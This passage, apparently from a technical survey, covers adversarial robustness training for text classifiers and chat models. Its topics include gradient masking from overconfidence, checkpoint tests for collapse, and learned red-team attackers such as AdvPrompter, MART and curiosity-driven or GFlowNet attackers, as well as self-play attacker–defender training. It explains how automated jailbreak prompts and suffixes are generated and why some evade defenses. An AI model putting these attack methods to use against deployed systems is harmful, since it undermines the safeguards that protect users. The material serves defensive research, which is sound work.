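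The evidence for using a single step in FAT is a comparison on 1,000 IMDB reviews, where one-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in over 90 percent of coordinates. But the comparison used models from ordinary fine-tuning and PGD training, not a model trained with FAT. One-step training on images also started with well-aligned gradients, and the alignment disappeared only during catastrophic overfitting. The signs may agree simply because the perturbation is so small. Its length is about 0.2 for a whole review, or 0.012 per word if spread evenly over 268 words.

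The training curves are more reassuring. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy under TextFooler after 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs. It rose quickly and then levelled off, except for a slight decline on IMDB after epoch 30, which they attribute to the perturbations becoming too similar from one epoch to the next. Making the perturbation five times as long reduced accuracy under attack, but it remained higher than that of every competing method. None of this looks like a collapse to zero, but TextFooler replaces words, and Yang and colleagues ran no multi-step embedding attack on the FAT models.

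*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) varied the number of attack steps, also on BERT. Accuracy on unchanged text peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD training and 30 for a variant of FreeLB. However, the experiment omitted the projection that keeps the perturbation inside the ball. Without it, $t$ steps of size $\alpha$ can produce a perturbation of length about $t\alpha$, so adding steps also enlarges the perturbation set. Size alone has a large effect, since raising the limit from 0.01 to 1 with the projection in place increased a PGD-trained model's accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8 to 45.2 percent. The benefit of extra steps may therefore come from longer perturbations rather than a better search.

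Zhu and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they ran a 2,000-step embedding attack on their FreeLB classifiers, which had trained with only two or three attack steps. The result is evidence against catastrophic overfitting, but the attack was confined to a small ball around each input. FreeLB also averages over attack steps, which may make it more stable than training on the last step alone.

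### When confidence hides the errors

An attack on a text classifier can also fail because the model is too confident, as embedding PGD with normalized gradients showed. Dividing the logits $z_c$ by a temperature $T$ changes how confident a classifier is:

$$P_T(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident, and a temperature above 1 makes it less so. Temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the model's answer to each text stays the same, and the same texts fool it.

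Suppose TextFooler is attacking a two-class classifier whose correct class leads by 3 in the logits, giving that class a probability of 95.3 percent. A substitution that cuts the lead to 2 lowers the probability to 88.1 percent, and this drop shows that the word matters. At $T=0.1$ the leads are 30 and 20, and both probabilities round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The substitution is just as useful to the attack, but it no longer produces a measurable drop.

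*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* demonstrated this on Rotten Tomatoes by rescaling the logits of an ordinary DeBERTa model. The rescaling raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 17.8 to 54.4 percent without changing the model's prediction on any given text. TextFooler ranks words by importance, and its rankings for the original and rescaled models had an average correlation of only 0.29.

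Training can produce the same effect by accident. In this study the cause was gradient normalization, which rescales the parameter gradient to a fixed length at every update. DDi, the corrected descent method of Latorre and colleagues, includes this step. An attacker can undo the effect by choosing the temperature that best fits the model's probabilities to a labelled validation set, searching for adversarial texts on the rescaled copy, and then giving those texts to the original model. All figures are percentages:

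| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, logits rescaled | 99.98 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, normalized gradients | 99.96 | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| DDi | 99.97 | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| PGD on embeddings, normalized gradients | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 |

The model in the third row showed an apparent gain that then disappeared, even though it had no adversarial training. The illusion was therefore gradient masking rather than catastrophic overfitting, which occurs only when a model overfits to the attack used in training.

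Transferred attacks also revealed the masking, but not its full extent. DDi's accuracy was 61.1 percent under a direct PWWS attack and 50.0 percent on texts that PWWS had altered to fool the ordinary model. The recalibrated attack reduced DDi's accuracy to 23.1 percent.

The number of inner steps also mattered. The table gives DDi's percentage accuracy under PWWS for models trained with three perturbations per text.

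| Attack steps in training | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 55.5 | 31.1 |
| 7 | 40.1 | 31.2 |

As the search got longer, apparent robustness, measured before recalibration, fell and real robustness rose, at least from three steps to five. Testing only before recalibration would therefore favor the attack with the shortest search, which produced the worst model. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points at five steps.

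FAT's high scores under TextFooler need the same check, because 30 epochs of training may well have made its models very confident. Yang and colleagues do not report a recalibrated attack, but they did test FAT with GBDA, which uses gradients to search over word choices. Under GBDA, FAT kept 46.8 percent accuracy on IMDB, while ordinary BERT kept 0.4 percent. FAT therefore probably does improve robustness, but by less than its TextFooler scores suggest.

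Training at a high temperature also provides real robustness. Training at $T=200$, with normalized gradients but no attack, raised accuracy under recalibrated TextFooler from 18.8 to 26.8 percent, more than PGD on embeddings achieved.

The miscalibration study covers only classifiers like BERT. Extreme confidence would probably interfere less with GCG, which uses the log-probability of a target reply. Probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-14}$ are both nearly zero, but their natural logarithms differ by 11.5, so the search can still rank the suffixes.

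### A test at every checkpoint

A test for collapse in a chat model has to compare searches of different strength on the same model and the same ball. Let $J$ be the log-probability of the harmful reply, which the attacker tries to raise. At each checkpoint, the trainer computes its average over a fixed set of harmful requests that were not in the training data:

- $J_0$, on the unchanged requests;
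- $J_{\text{train}}$, under the attack used in training;
- $J_{\text{long}}$, under the same attack with many more steps and restarts, in the same ball and with the same target;
- $J_{\text{text}}$, under an independent search over real prompts, such as GCG.

If the long search also tries the unchanged request and the training attack's result, and keeps the best point it finds, then

$$J_{\text{long}}\ge\max(J_0,\,J_{\text{train}})$$

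and the gap $J_{\text{long}}-J_{\text{train}}$ is a lower bound on how much the training attack misses. A steady gap means only that the attack is weak. Collapse would appear as a sudden fall in $J_{\text{train}}$ together with a sudden rise in $J_{\text{long}}$.

A high $J_{\text{text}}$ could result from either masking or poor transfer, because a prompt with a suffix is outside the ball. To tell which, the trainer needs another attack inside the ball that doesn't depend on the current model's gradients. One option is to reuse perturbations computed on an earlier checkpoint. This is easy with CAT and CAPO, which train small additions to the model's linear layers and so presumably leave the token embeddings unchanged.

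| $J_{\text{train}}$ | $J_{\text{long}}$ | Reused perturbations | $J_{\text{text}}$ | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls suddenly | Rises suddenly | Any | Any | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Low | Low | High | Any | Gradient masking |
| Low | Low | Low | High | Poor transfer |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | No failure found |

A model that refuses every request would fall in the last row, so the trainer must also count how many harmless requests the model answers when given them in the chat template without an attack.

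The share of requests on which the training attack lowers $J$ instead of raising it could give early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In image training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* found a few such failed attacks before the collapse, when the classifier was only slightly distorted.

The checks have to be frequent, because the image collapse that Pan recorded took about 75 batches and a whole CAPO run has only 360 updates. A check every 20 updates would be reasonable. If each check runs a long search on ten requests, with 100 steps and three restarts, the 18 checks would take 108,000 passes through the model. By the counting method of Xhonneux and colleagues, one-step CAPO training would take about 138,000 passes and ten-step training takes 553,000. One-step training with these checks would still need less than half the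 passes of ten-step training.

GCG is too slow to run this often. At 20 minutes per request, ten requests take more than three hours, so it makes sense to save GCG for the final model and for checkpoints before and after a sudden change. Its results are also harder to interpret. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Nicholas Carlini's observation that it is unclear how to check whether a model is robust to text jailbreaks, because the search is so hard. A high $J_{\text{text}}$ proves that a weakness exists, but a low one may mean only that the search failed. A low value is stronger evidence of robustness if the same search, with the same budget, succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable.

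## Learned attackers as fast approximate solvers, 2017 to 2025

GCG takes about 20 minutes to attack one request, and it starts each new search from scratch even though attacks on different inputs often have a lot in common. An amortized attacker is a model trained to output attacks directly. Training it takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all later attacks, each of which takes only a pass through the attacker. Researchers built such attackers for image classifiers from 2017 and for chatbots from 2022.

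### Expressiveness, learning and lag

Let $g_\phi$ be an attacker with parameters $\phi$ that turns an image into an allowed change. Its average success can't exceed the robust loss:

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+g_\phi(x),\,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Call the right side $R(\theta)$ and the left side $J^*(\theta)$, and let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the average loss under the attacker the trainer actually has. Suppose that this attacker last trained against an older defender $\theta_0$. Its shortfall is then exactly

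$$\underbrace{R(\theta)-J^*(\theta)}_{\text{expressiveness}}+\underbrace{J^*(\theta_0)-J(\theta_0,\phi)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{J^*(\theta)-J^*(\theta_0)+J(\theta_0,\phi)-J(\theta,\phi)}_{\text{lag}}$$

The expressiveness gap comes from attacks that no setting of $\phi$ can produce for the right inputs. The learning gap is how much the attacker would have improved with more training against the old defender, and the lag comes from changes to the defender since that training. If moving the defender's parameters by a distance $d$ changes each loss by at most $Gd$, the lag is at most $2Gd$. The same bound holds for the stored attacks in R2D2's pool.

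Take an attacker so simple that it must apply the same change to every image, with these losses:

| Change | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_1$ | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| $\delta_2$ | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Best for each image | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The best this attacker can do is 2.0, so its expressiveness gap is 0.5. If its training stops at $\delta_1$, the learning gap adds 0.75. The defender then trains against $\delta_1$ until both losses in the first row are 0.5. This lowers the attacker's score to 0.5 but the robust loss only to 2.0, because $\delta_2$ works as well as before. The expressiveness gap has closed, but the shortfall has grown from 1.25 to 1.5. Half of the new shortfall comes from learning and half from lag. A trainer who sees only the attacker's score would interpret nearly all of its drop as progress.

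### Attack networks for images

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that turn an image into an adversarial example for one fixed classifier. The training loss penalizes both the distance between the two images and the distance between the classifier's output and a desired output, in which a chosen wrong class comes first and the other classes keep their order. A weight on the image distance discourages large changes but sets no hard limit on them. Lowering that weight tenfold raised the success rate of one design on MNIST from 69.1 to 95.9 percent but made the digits less recognizable.

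These attacks were much less effective against classifiers they had not been trained against. One set of attack networks succeeded on 82.5 percent of digits against its own classifier, but on 15.7 percent against another with the same architecture and different starting weights. Against three other architectures, success ranged from 7.7 to 28.9 percent. Training against three classifiers at once improved transfer, with success rates of 34.7 and 64.1 percent against two classifiers not used in training.

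Baluja and Fischer suggested using their attack networks in adversarial training. Their plan was to train several networks on a checkpoint of the classifier, mix their images into each batch, and replace any network that stopped succeeding as the classifier changed. They hoped the variety of attacks would improve robustness. However, one of their ImageNet designs learned to add nearly the same faint football to every photograph, much like the simple attacker in the table.

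*Machine vs Machine* (2017) trained a classifier against a small attack network with three layers of 300 units. It concluded that learned attacks form a different class from gradient attacks, so a defence against one may not work against the other.

In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, Wang and Yu (2019) trained an attacker and a classifier together from random weights. They first measured how well different attackers did against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker that saw only the label, and so had only ten patterns to choose from, cut accuracy from 91.6 to 11.2 percent. The best attacker that saw the image cut it to 6.1 percent, and ten-step PGD cut it to 1.3 percent. Even a very limited attacker can therefore remove most of an undefended network's accuracy. The same attackers lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy of 75.7 percent by at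 most about one point.

In joint training, the classifier tended to overpower the attacker. Training settled at points where the attacker seemed stuck, although a few more gradient steps would have improved it. Wang and Yu therefore gave the attacker five gradient steps on each batch, and on MNIST 25 steps for every classifier update. Their PGD attack took ten steps, so the learned attacker no longer saved any on MNIST.

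The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier was 91.1 percent accurate on unchanged images and 44.3 percent under ten-step PGD, compared with 75.3 and 41.2 percent for the paper's own PGD-trained baseline. But other groups' PGD-trained networks reached about 87 percent on unchanged images, so this baseline was weak. The new classifier's accuracy also fell from 72.8 percent under FGSM to 44.3 under PGD, a much larger drop than the baseline's, and a longer attack might have lowered it further. On MNIST, PGD training did better, at 92.9 percent against 87.1.

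### Giving the attacker a gradient

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared attackers that take different inputs. The accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10, and those for PGD come from earlier published work.

| Training attack | Unchanged images | PGD, 20 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | 1,311 |
| Network given the image | 94.53 | 0.01 | 294 |
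| Network given the image and its gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 | 618 |
| The same network applied twice | 85.35 | 54.32 | 805 |

Training against the network that received only the image gave no robustness. Adding the loss gradient to the input did, probably because the gradient depends on the current classifier. It reflects each classifier update immediately, whereas an attacker that receives only the image can adapt only by updating its own weights. The gradient therefore reduces the attacker's lag, but the attacker is then only partly amortized, since it needs a backward pass through the classifier for each image, and is closer to a learned version of the FGSM step. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) likewise replaced the hand-designed attack rule with a learned one, and combined it with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES.

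The complete failure of the image-only attacker is hard to reconcile with the 44 percent that Wang and Yu reported for a similar design. They gave their attacker more steps per batch and stabilized the classifier's updates, so a smaller learning gap may explain the difference, but nobody tested its effect separately.

The gain in robustness over PGD training is also uncertain, and it looks less secure than the saving in time. Accuracy for the network with one gradient fell from 51.17 percent under 20 PGD steps to 47.72 percent under 100. A later group, which could not reproduce the published results, retrained the method with its own settings and got 48.55 percent under 20 steps, compared with 50.03 percent for its PGD-trained network.

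### Distributions instead of single changes

That later group was Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. Their attacker chooses a probability distribution over changes for each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{p_i\in\mathcal{P}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which increases as the distribution spreads out. Without this term, an optimal attacker could put all the probability on a worst-case change, and the problem would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

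Dong and colleagues proved a version of Danskin's theorem for this problem. They assume that the objective has a continuous gradient in $\theta$ and that the densities in $\mathcal{P}$ are bounded and equicontinuous, which roughly means that none of them can be arbitrarily steep. If $\mathcal{P}$ is also closed, the conditions on the densities make it compact, as the theorem requires.

The entropy term helps make the attacker's best distribution unique. The expected loss is linear in the distribution and the entropy is strictly concave, so only one distribution is best if the attacker may mix any two allowed distributions. But the experiments use a normal distribution for each pixel, squeezed into the allowed range. A mixture of two such distributions usually doesn't have the same form, so ties remain possible.

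Dong and colleagues tried three versions. The slowest runs a separate seven-step optimization of the mean and spread for each image. The amortized version trains a network to output the mean and spread from the image and the loss gradients at the image and at its FGSM example. The implicit version also feeds random numbers into the network, which outputs a change to the image directly. This version can represent more complicated distributions, but they could not prove that it meets the theorem's conditions. In both network versions, the attacker and classifier take gradient steps simultaneously, so the attacker is never at the exact maximum that the theorem requires.

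These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at $\varepsilon=8/255$. An image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all six attacks in the test.

| Training | Unchanged images | Under all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 86.91 | 48.26 |
| Separate optimization | 86.89 | 50.56 |
| Amortized | 87.82 | 50.04 |
| Implicit | 88.00 | 49.81 |

Separate optimization took nearly five times as long as PGD training, while the amortized versions took little more than half as long. Amortization was thus roughly ten times faster than separate optimization, with a loss of half a point of robustness. Dong and colleagues suspect that the generator network is too small to learn the right region for every image, which would be an expressiveness gap. When the amortized attacker was retrained against the finished PGD-trained classifier, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50.46 percent, almost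 as low as the 50.03 percent reached with 20-step PGD.

With early stopping and better-chosen weight decay, the advantage of amortized training over PGD training nearly disappeared. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network kept 54.20 percent accuracy and the amortized version kept 54.58 percent. Speed is still the better reason to use amortized training on images.

### Language models that write attacks

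For a chatbot, the attacker is a second language model that writes prompts. The loss gradient can't pass through the choice of a token, so the trainer usually rewards the attacker for successful prompts through reinforcement learning or fine-tunes it on them.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write questions that attacked a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. A classifier scored how offensive the chatbot's replies were, and reinforcement learning adjusted the attacker to raise that score. A penalty for moving far from the original language model kept the questions readable. Perez and colleagues proposed using the successful questions to improve the chatbot but did not retrain it, so they did not measure how much this would help a defender.

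MART, by Suyu Ge and colleagues (2023), trains both the attacker and the defender in rounds. The attacker fine-tunes on prompts that drew unsafe replies. The defender then answers new prompts from the attacker and fine-tunes on the answers that reward models rate as both safe and helpful. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe replies on adversarial benchmarks had fallen by up to 84.7 percent, while helpfulness on ordinary prompts had stayed stable. The attacker lags behind the defender between rounds and catches up in the next one.

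AdvPrompter, by Anselm Paulus and colleagues (2024), is the closest replacement for GCG. Given a harmful request, it writes a readable suffix. It is trained to produce suffixes that make a chosen compliant opening more probable and that are likely text under a base language model. Training alternates between searching for suffixes and fine-tuning the attacker on those found. The search takes candidate tokens from the attacker's own predictions and keeps those that do best against the target model, which requires the target's output probabilities but no gradients through it. Once trained, AdvPrompter writes a suffix in seconds, about 800 times faster than the optimization methods it was compared with. After Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to refuse requests carrying its suffixes, the attacks succeeded much less often and MMLU scores stayed high.

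A drop of this kind is weak evidence of robustness until the attacker has been retrained against the new defender. In Baluja and Fischer's experiment, giving the defender different starting weights cut an attack network's success from 82.5 to 15.7 percent without any adversarial training. MART's benchmark prompts avoid this problem because they don't come from its attacker, but they are fixed and can't adapt to the defender.

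### The penalized maximum

The penalty used by Perez and colleagues changes the inner problem in a way that can be solved on paper. Let $r_\theta(z)$ be the reward for prompt $z$, for instance the probability that the defender's reply is harmful. Let $q_0$ be the base model's distribution over prompts and $q$ the attacker's. The attacker maximizes

$$F(q)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[r_\theta(z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

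Define a reweighted version of the base model,

$$q^*(z)=\frac{q_0(z)\,e^{r_\theta(z)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_0}\big[e^{r_\theta(z)/\beta}\big]$$

Taking logarithms gives $r_\theta(z)=\beta\log\big(q^*(z)/q_0(z)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $F$ leaves

$$F(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. So $q^*$ is the only solution, and the maximum value is $V_\beta(\theta)=\beta\log Z$.

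Suppose there are only three prompts. The base model writes them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1.

| | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 1.076 | 234.5 |
| Value $\beta\log Z$ | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| $q^*$ | 0.837, 0.138, 0.025 | 0.004, 0.057, 0.939 |
| Expected reward under $q^*$ | 0.09 | 0.97 |

The true maximum is 1. With $\beta=1$, the penalty keeps the attacker so close to the base model that it writes the worst prompt only 2.5 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it writes that prompt 94 percent of the time, but the value is still only 0.55 because moving that far from the base model incurs a penalty of 0.42.

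Since $q^*$ is unique, the ties that cause trouble for Danskin's theorem disappear, and the penalized value has a true gradient:

$$\nabla V_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q^*}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(z)\big]$$

A trainer who samples prompts from $q^*$ and lowers their reward therefore descends $V_\beta$, if the steps are short enough. The trainer must lower the same reward that the attacker raises, and the attacker must be exactly at its optimum. Let its score fall short of $V_\beta$ by $\tau$, so that $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)=\tau/\beta$. If no prompt's gradient is longer than $G$, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence, gives

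$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_\theta r_\theta]-\nabla V_\beta(\theta)\big\|\;\le\;G\sqrt{2\tau/\beta}$$

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for strongly concave attacks, with $\beta$ in place of the curvature. For a shortfall of 0.01, the error can reach $0.14G$ at $\beta=1$ and $0.45G$ at $\beta=0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ brings the penalized problem closer to the real one but weakens the guarantee for a slightly suboptimal attacker.

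The solution also covers only prompts that the base model can produce. If $q_0(z)=0$, then $q^*(z)=0$ whatever the reward, and very improbable prompts are almost as safe from discovery. For every prompt,

$$r_\theta(z)\;\le\;V_\beta(\theta)+\beta\log\frac{1}{q_0(z)}$$

so a low value limits the reward of probable prompts tightly and that of improbable ones hardly at all. Take a string of 20 odd tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Its total probability is $10^{-80}$, and the last term is $184\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.005 before the bound told the trainer anything about that string. A defender could bring $V_\beta$ close to zero and remain open to GCG, whose suffixes are just such strings.

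### Mode collapse

In practice, attackers often produce far less variety than $q^*$ contains, which researchers call mode collapse. Perez and colleagues' most successful reinforcement-learning attacker drew offensive replies more than 40 percent of the time, but over three quarters of its questions contained the same word.

The formula for $F(q)$ shows that an attacker loses little by writing only one style of prompt. Suppose $q^*$ divides its probability equally between role-play prompts and prompts in a foreign language. An attacker that writes only role-play has a KL divergence of $\log 2$ from $q^*$ and loses $0.69\beta$, or 0.07 at $\beta=0.1$. With $n$ equally good styles, an attacker that writes only one loses $\beta\log n$. Reinforcement learning also makes a lost style hard to recover, because the attacker learns from the prompts it currently writes, and a style with a probability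 of one in 10,000 rarely appears among them.

Fine-tuning on successes has a similar effect. Suppose an attacker starts by using two styles of prompt equally often, and they succeed 60 and 40 percent of the time against a fixed defender. If the attacker learns to copy its successes exactly in each round, the better style makes up about 84 percent of its prompts after four rounds.

A collapsed attacker may succeed every time, so its success rate doesn't reveal that it covers too few styles of attack. If ten styles work and the attacker uses only one, the defender learns to resist that one and the measured success rate falls to zero, but the other nine still work. The attacker may then move to another style while the defender forgets the previous one. The trainer faces the familiar difficulty with ties, which is also why DDi needed several different attacks.

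One remedy is to reward novelty. Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), gave the attacker extra reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording or in sentence embedding. These measures compare texts, but adversarial training needs prompts that exploit different weaknesses. An attacker may score well on novelty by rephrasing one trick a hundred times, which teaches the defender to resist only that trick. It can also earn the novelty reward with prompts that don't work.

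Seanie Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming and safety tuning*, found that earlier methods either collapsed or lost effectiveness even with terms for novelty and diversity. They used a GFlowNet, a method that trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to a given score. Their score multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ by a power of the prompt's probability under a reference model. If that power is 1, the target is $q^*$ itself, the same optimum as before. The training loss differs:

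$$\big(\log Z_\phi+\log q_\phi(z)-\log S(z)\big)^2$$

Here $S(z)$ is the score and $Z_\phi$ is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $q_\phi$ is proportional to $S$. It can be computed on any prompt, including stored ones that the attacker no longer generates, so a style of attack found once can stay in training. Lee and colleagues then collected the successful prompts and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial attacker on them. A chat model tuned to refuse the resulting prompts also resisted attackers trained by other reinforcement-learning methods, which is better evidence of coverage than resistance to the attacker that supplied the data.

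Sampling in proportion to a score still favours the highest rewards when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.02$, a prompt with a reward of 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an equally probable prompt with a reward of 0.8, though both expose serious failures. Raising $\beta$ narrows this gap but also moves the attacker back towards harmless text. Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the image experiments, where a larger entropy weight improved robustness up to a point and then reduced it.

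Varying the defender instead of the reward may also make attacks more diverse. In preliminary runs against one defender, OpenAI's trained attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Training against many defenders with different strengths led it to look for each one's weaknesses. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the others, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence of diversity. This is evidence that the attacker adapts to its opponent, but it does not show how many different attacks the attacker has for any one defender.

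## Training attacker and defender together, 2023 to 2026

MART and AdvPrompter trained attacker and defender in turns, so each side faced a fixed opponent during its turn. Between 2023 and 2026, other groups treated the two as players in a game, and some updated both after every batch. In this approach, called self-play, attacker and defender both learn from the outcomes of their encounters. Self-play keeps the attacker from falling far behind, but training no longer solves the inner maximization. The attacker takes a step towards the prompt that the current defender handles worst, then the defender updates, and the attacker steps again.

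Such a pursuit can go on forever. In Cevher's example, the loss is $\theta\delta$, both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the trainer's best choice is $\theta=0$. Suppose the two sides take turns playing their best response to each other, starting from $\theta=1$. The attacker answers with 1, the trainer with −1, the attacker with −1, and the trainer with 1 again. The worst-case loss, $|\theta|$, is 1 in every round. Small gradient steps of size $\eta$ don't help if both sides take them simultaneously. The squared distance from $(0,0)$ then grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ with each step, and the pair spirals outwards until it reaches the limits. When the sides alternate best responses, though, the trainer's choices average to 0, the best choice, and several later methods rely on averages or mixtures.

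### Best responses that never settle

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best responses can fail in this way even for a linear classifier. Their setting has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in the first class and $-\mu_i$ in the second. The features are independent within each class, and the attacker may shift each one by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its relation to the label.

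If the classifier gives a positive weight to a feature with $\mu=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the worst attack shifts the feature by −0.02 in the first class, so its mean there becomes −0.01. A classifier fitted to the attacked data gives it a negative weight. The worst attack then shifts it by +0.02, its mean becomes 0.03, and the next classifier gives it a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues showed that the weights never converge if there are enough such features, $\varepsilon$ is more than twice their means, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

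The game has a saddle point, or equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its mean. The feature then averages 0 in both classes, so the trainer ignores it and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it differently. Every equilibrium has the same robust classifier. The attack that produces it is smaller than the largest allowed shift, because the largest shift makes the feature informative again with the opposite sign.

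Balcan and colleagues simulated data with 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that matched the label 70 percent of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier that labeled every unchanged input correctly but every attacked input incorrectly. When they instead minimized the robust loss directly, by writing the worst attack as a function of the classifier's weights, the classifier was right 70 percent of the time on both kinds of input, as the design of the data would suggest.

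A further experiment shows that the fault lies in taking more than one gradient step per round. On MNIST, with a linear classifier for 0s and 1s, the two methods did about equally well when the trainer took one step per round. Alternating training lost 10 points of accuracy under attack with two steps and almost 20 with three. Danskin's theorem explains the good one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. The first step after each attack follows the gradient of the robust loss wherever that gradient exists, so it matches the direct method's step. Later steps in the round keep lowering the loss on an attack that may no longer be the worst.

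PGD training of neural networks recomputes the attack after every step, so the proof does not imply that this training will fail. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also cautions that this kind of game theory had covered only toy models. The result matters more when the attacker needs many updates to catch up with the defender, as a language model does.

### Populations of models

If a single attacker and a single defender cycle instead of converging, one remedy is to keep their earlier versions. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, gave each side a growing population of language models and a probability for choosing each one. This is a practical way to randomize, and Meunier and colleagues had shown for image classifiers that randomizing can restore an approximate equilibrium.

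The attacker and defender hold a conversation of several rounds. A toxic reply scores $+c$ for the attacker and $-c$ for the defender, a clearly non-toxic one scores $+d$ for the defender and $-d$ for the attacker, and a neutral one scores zero for both. Each side's total is the sum of its scores over the rounds, and the game is zero-sum because the two totals always cancel. Each iteration has four steps.

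1. Train a new attacker by reinforcement learning against defenders drawn from the current mixture, with a bonus for differing from earlier attackers.
2. Train a new defender against the mixture of attackers in the same way.
3. Let the new models play all the others, and enter the average scores in a table.
4. Compute an approximate equilibrium of the table, which gives the new mixtures.

Ma and colleagues measure progress by exploitability, the total the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response. In the game with loss $\theta\delta$, the pair $\theta=1$, $\delta=1$ has an exploitability of 2, because the trainer could lower the loss from 1 to −1. Once both populations contain 1 and −1, the solver gives each a probability of one half, and exploitability falls to 0.

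Ma and colleagues prove that the method approaches an equilibrium if the diversity bonus has a suitable shape and fades over time. The proof assumes that each new model is nearly a best response, which reinforcement learning on a language model does not guarantee. In experiments with 3-billion-parameter models on both sides, they report stronger attackers and safer defenders than when only one side learns. As an example of one-sided training, they cite an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which asked about stealing in 54.7 percent of its prompts and about killing in 23.1 percent.

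A practical drawback of keeping a population is that the defender's equilibrium strategy is a mixture. To get its protection, a company would have to run several models and choose among them at random.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, instead used a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to hide its purpose or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request as defender. In each role it reasons before it writes, and that reasoning is hidden from the other role.

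A separate classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. With $h$ and $r$ as fixed amounts, the defender's reward has two parts:

| Prompt | Reply | For harm | For refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $+h$ | $+r$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h$ | $-r$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | $+h$ | $-r$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $+h$ | $-r$ |
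| Harmless | Harmless answer | $+h$ | $+r$ |

The attacker receives the negative of both parts, so it can also win by provoking a refusal of a harmless request. Both roles get a small bonus for correct formatting, and the attacker gets another if its rewrite stays harmful or harmless like the original. At each training step, the model plays a batch of games with its weights frozen and is then updated once on the games from both roles. Liu and colleagues found it important to normalize rewards separately for each role, since the shared weights receive opposite signals.

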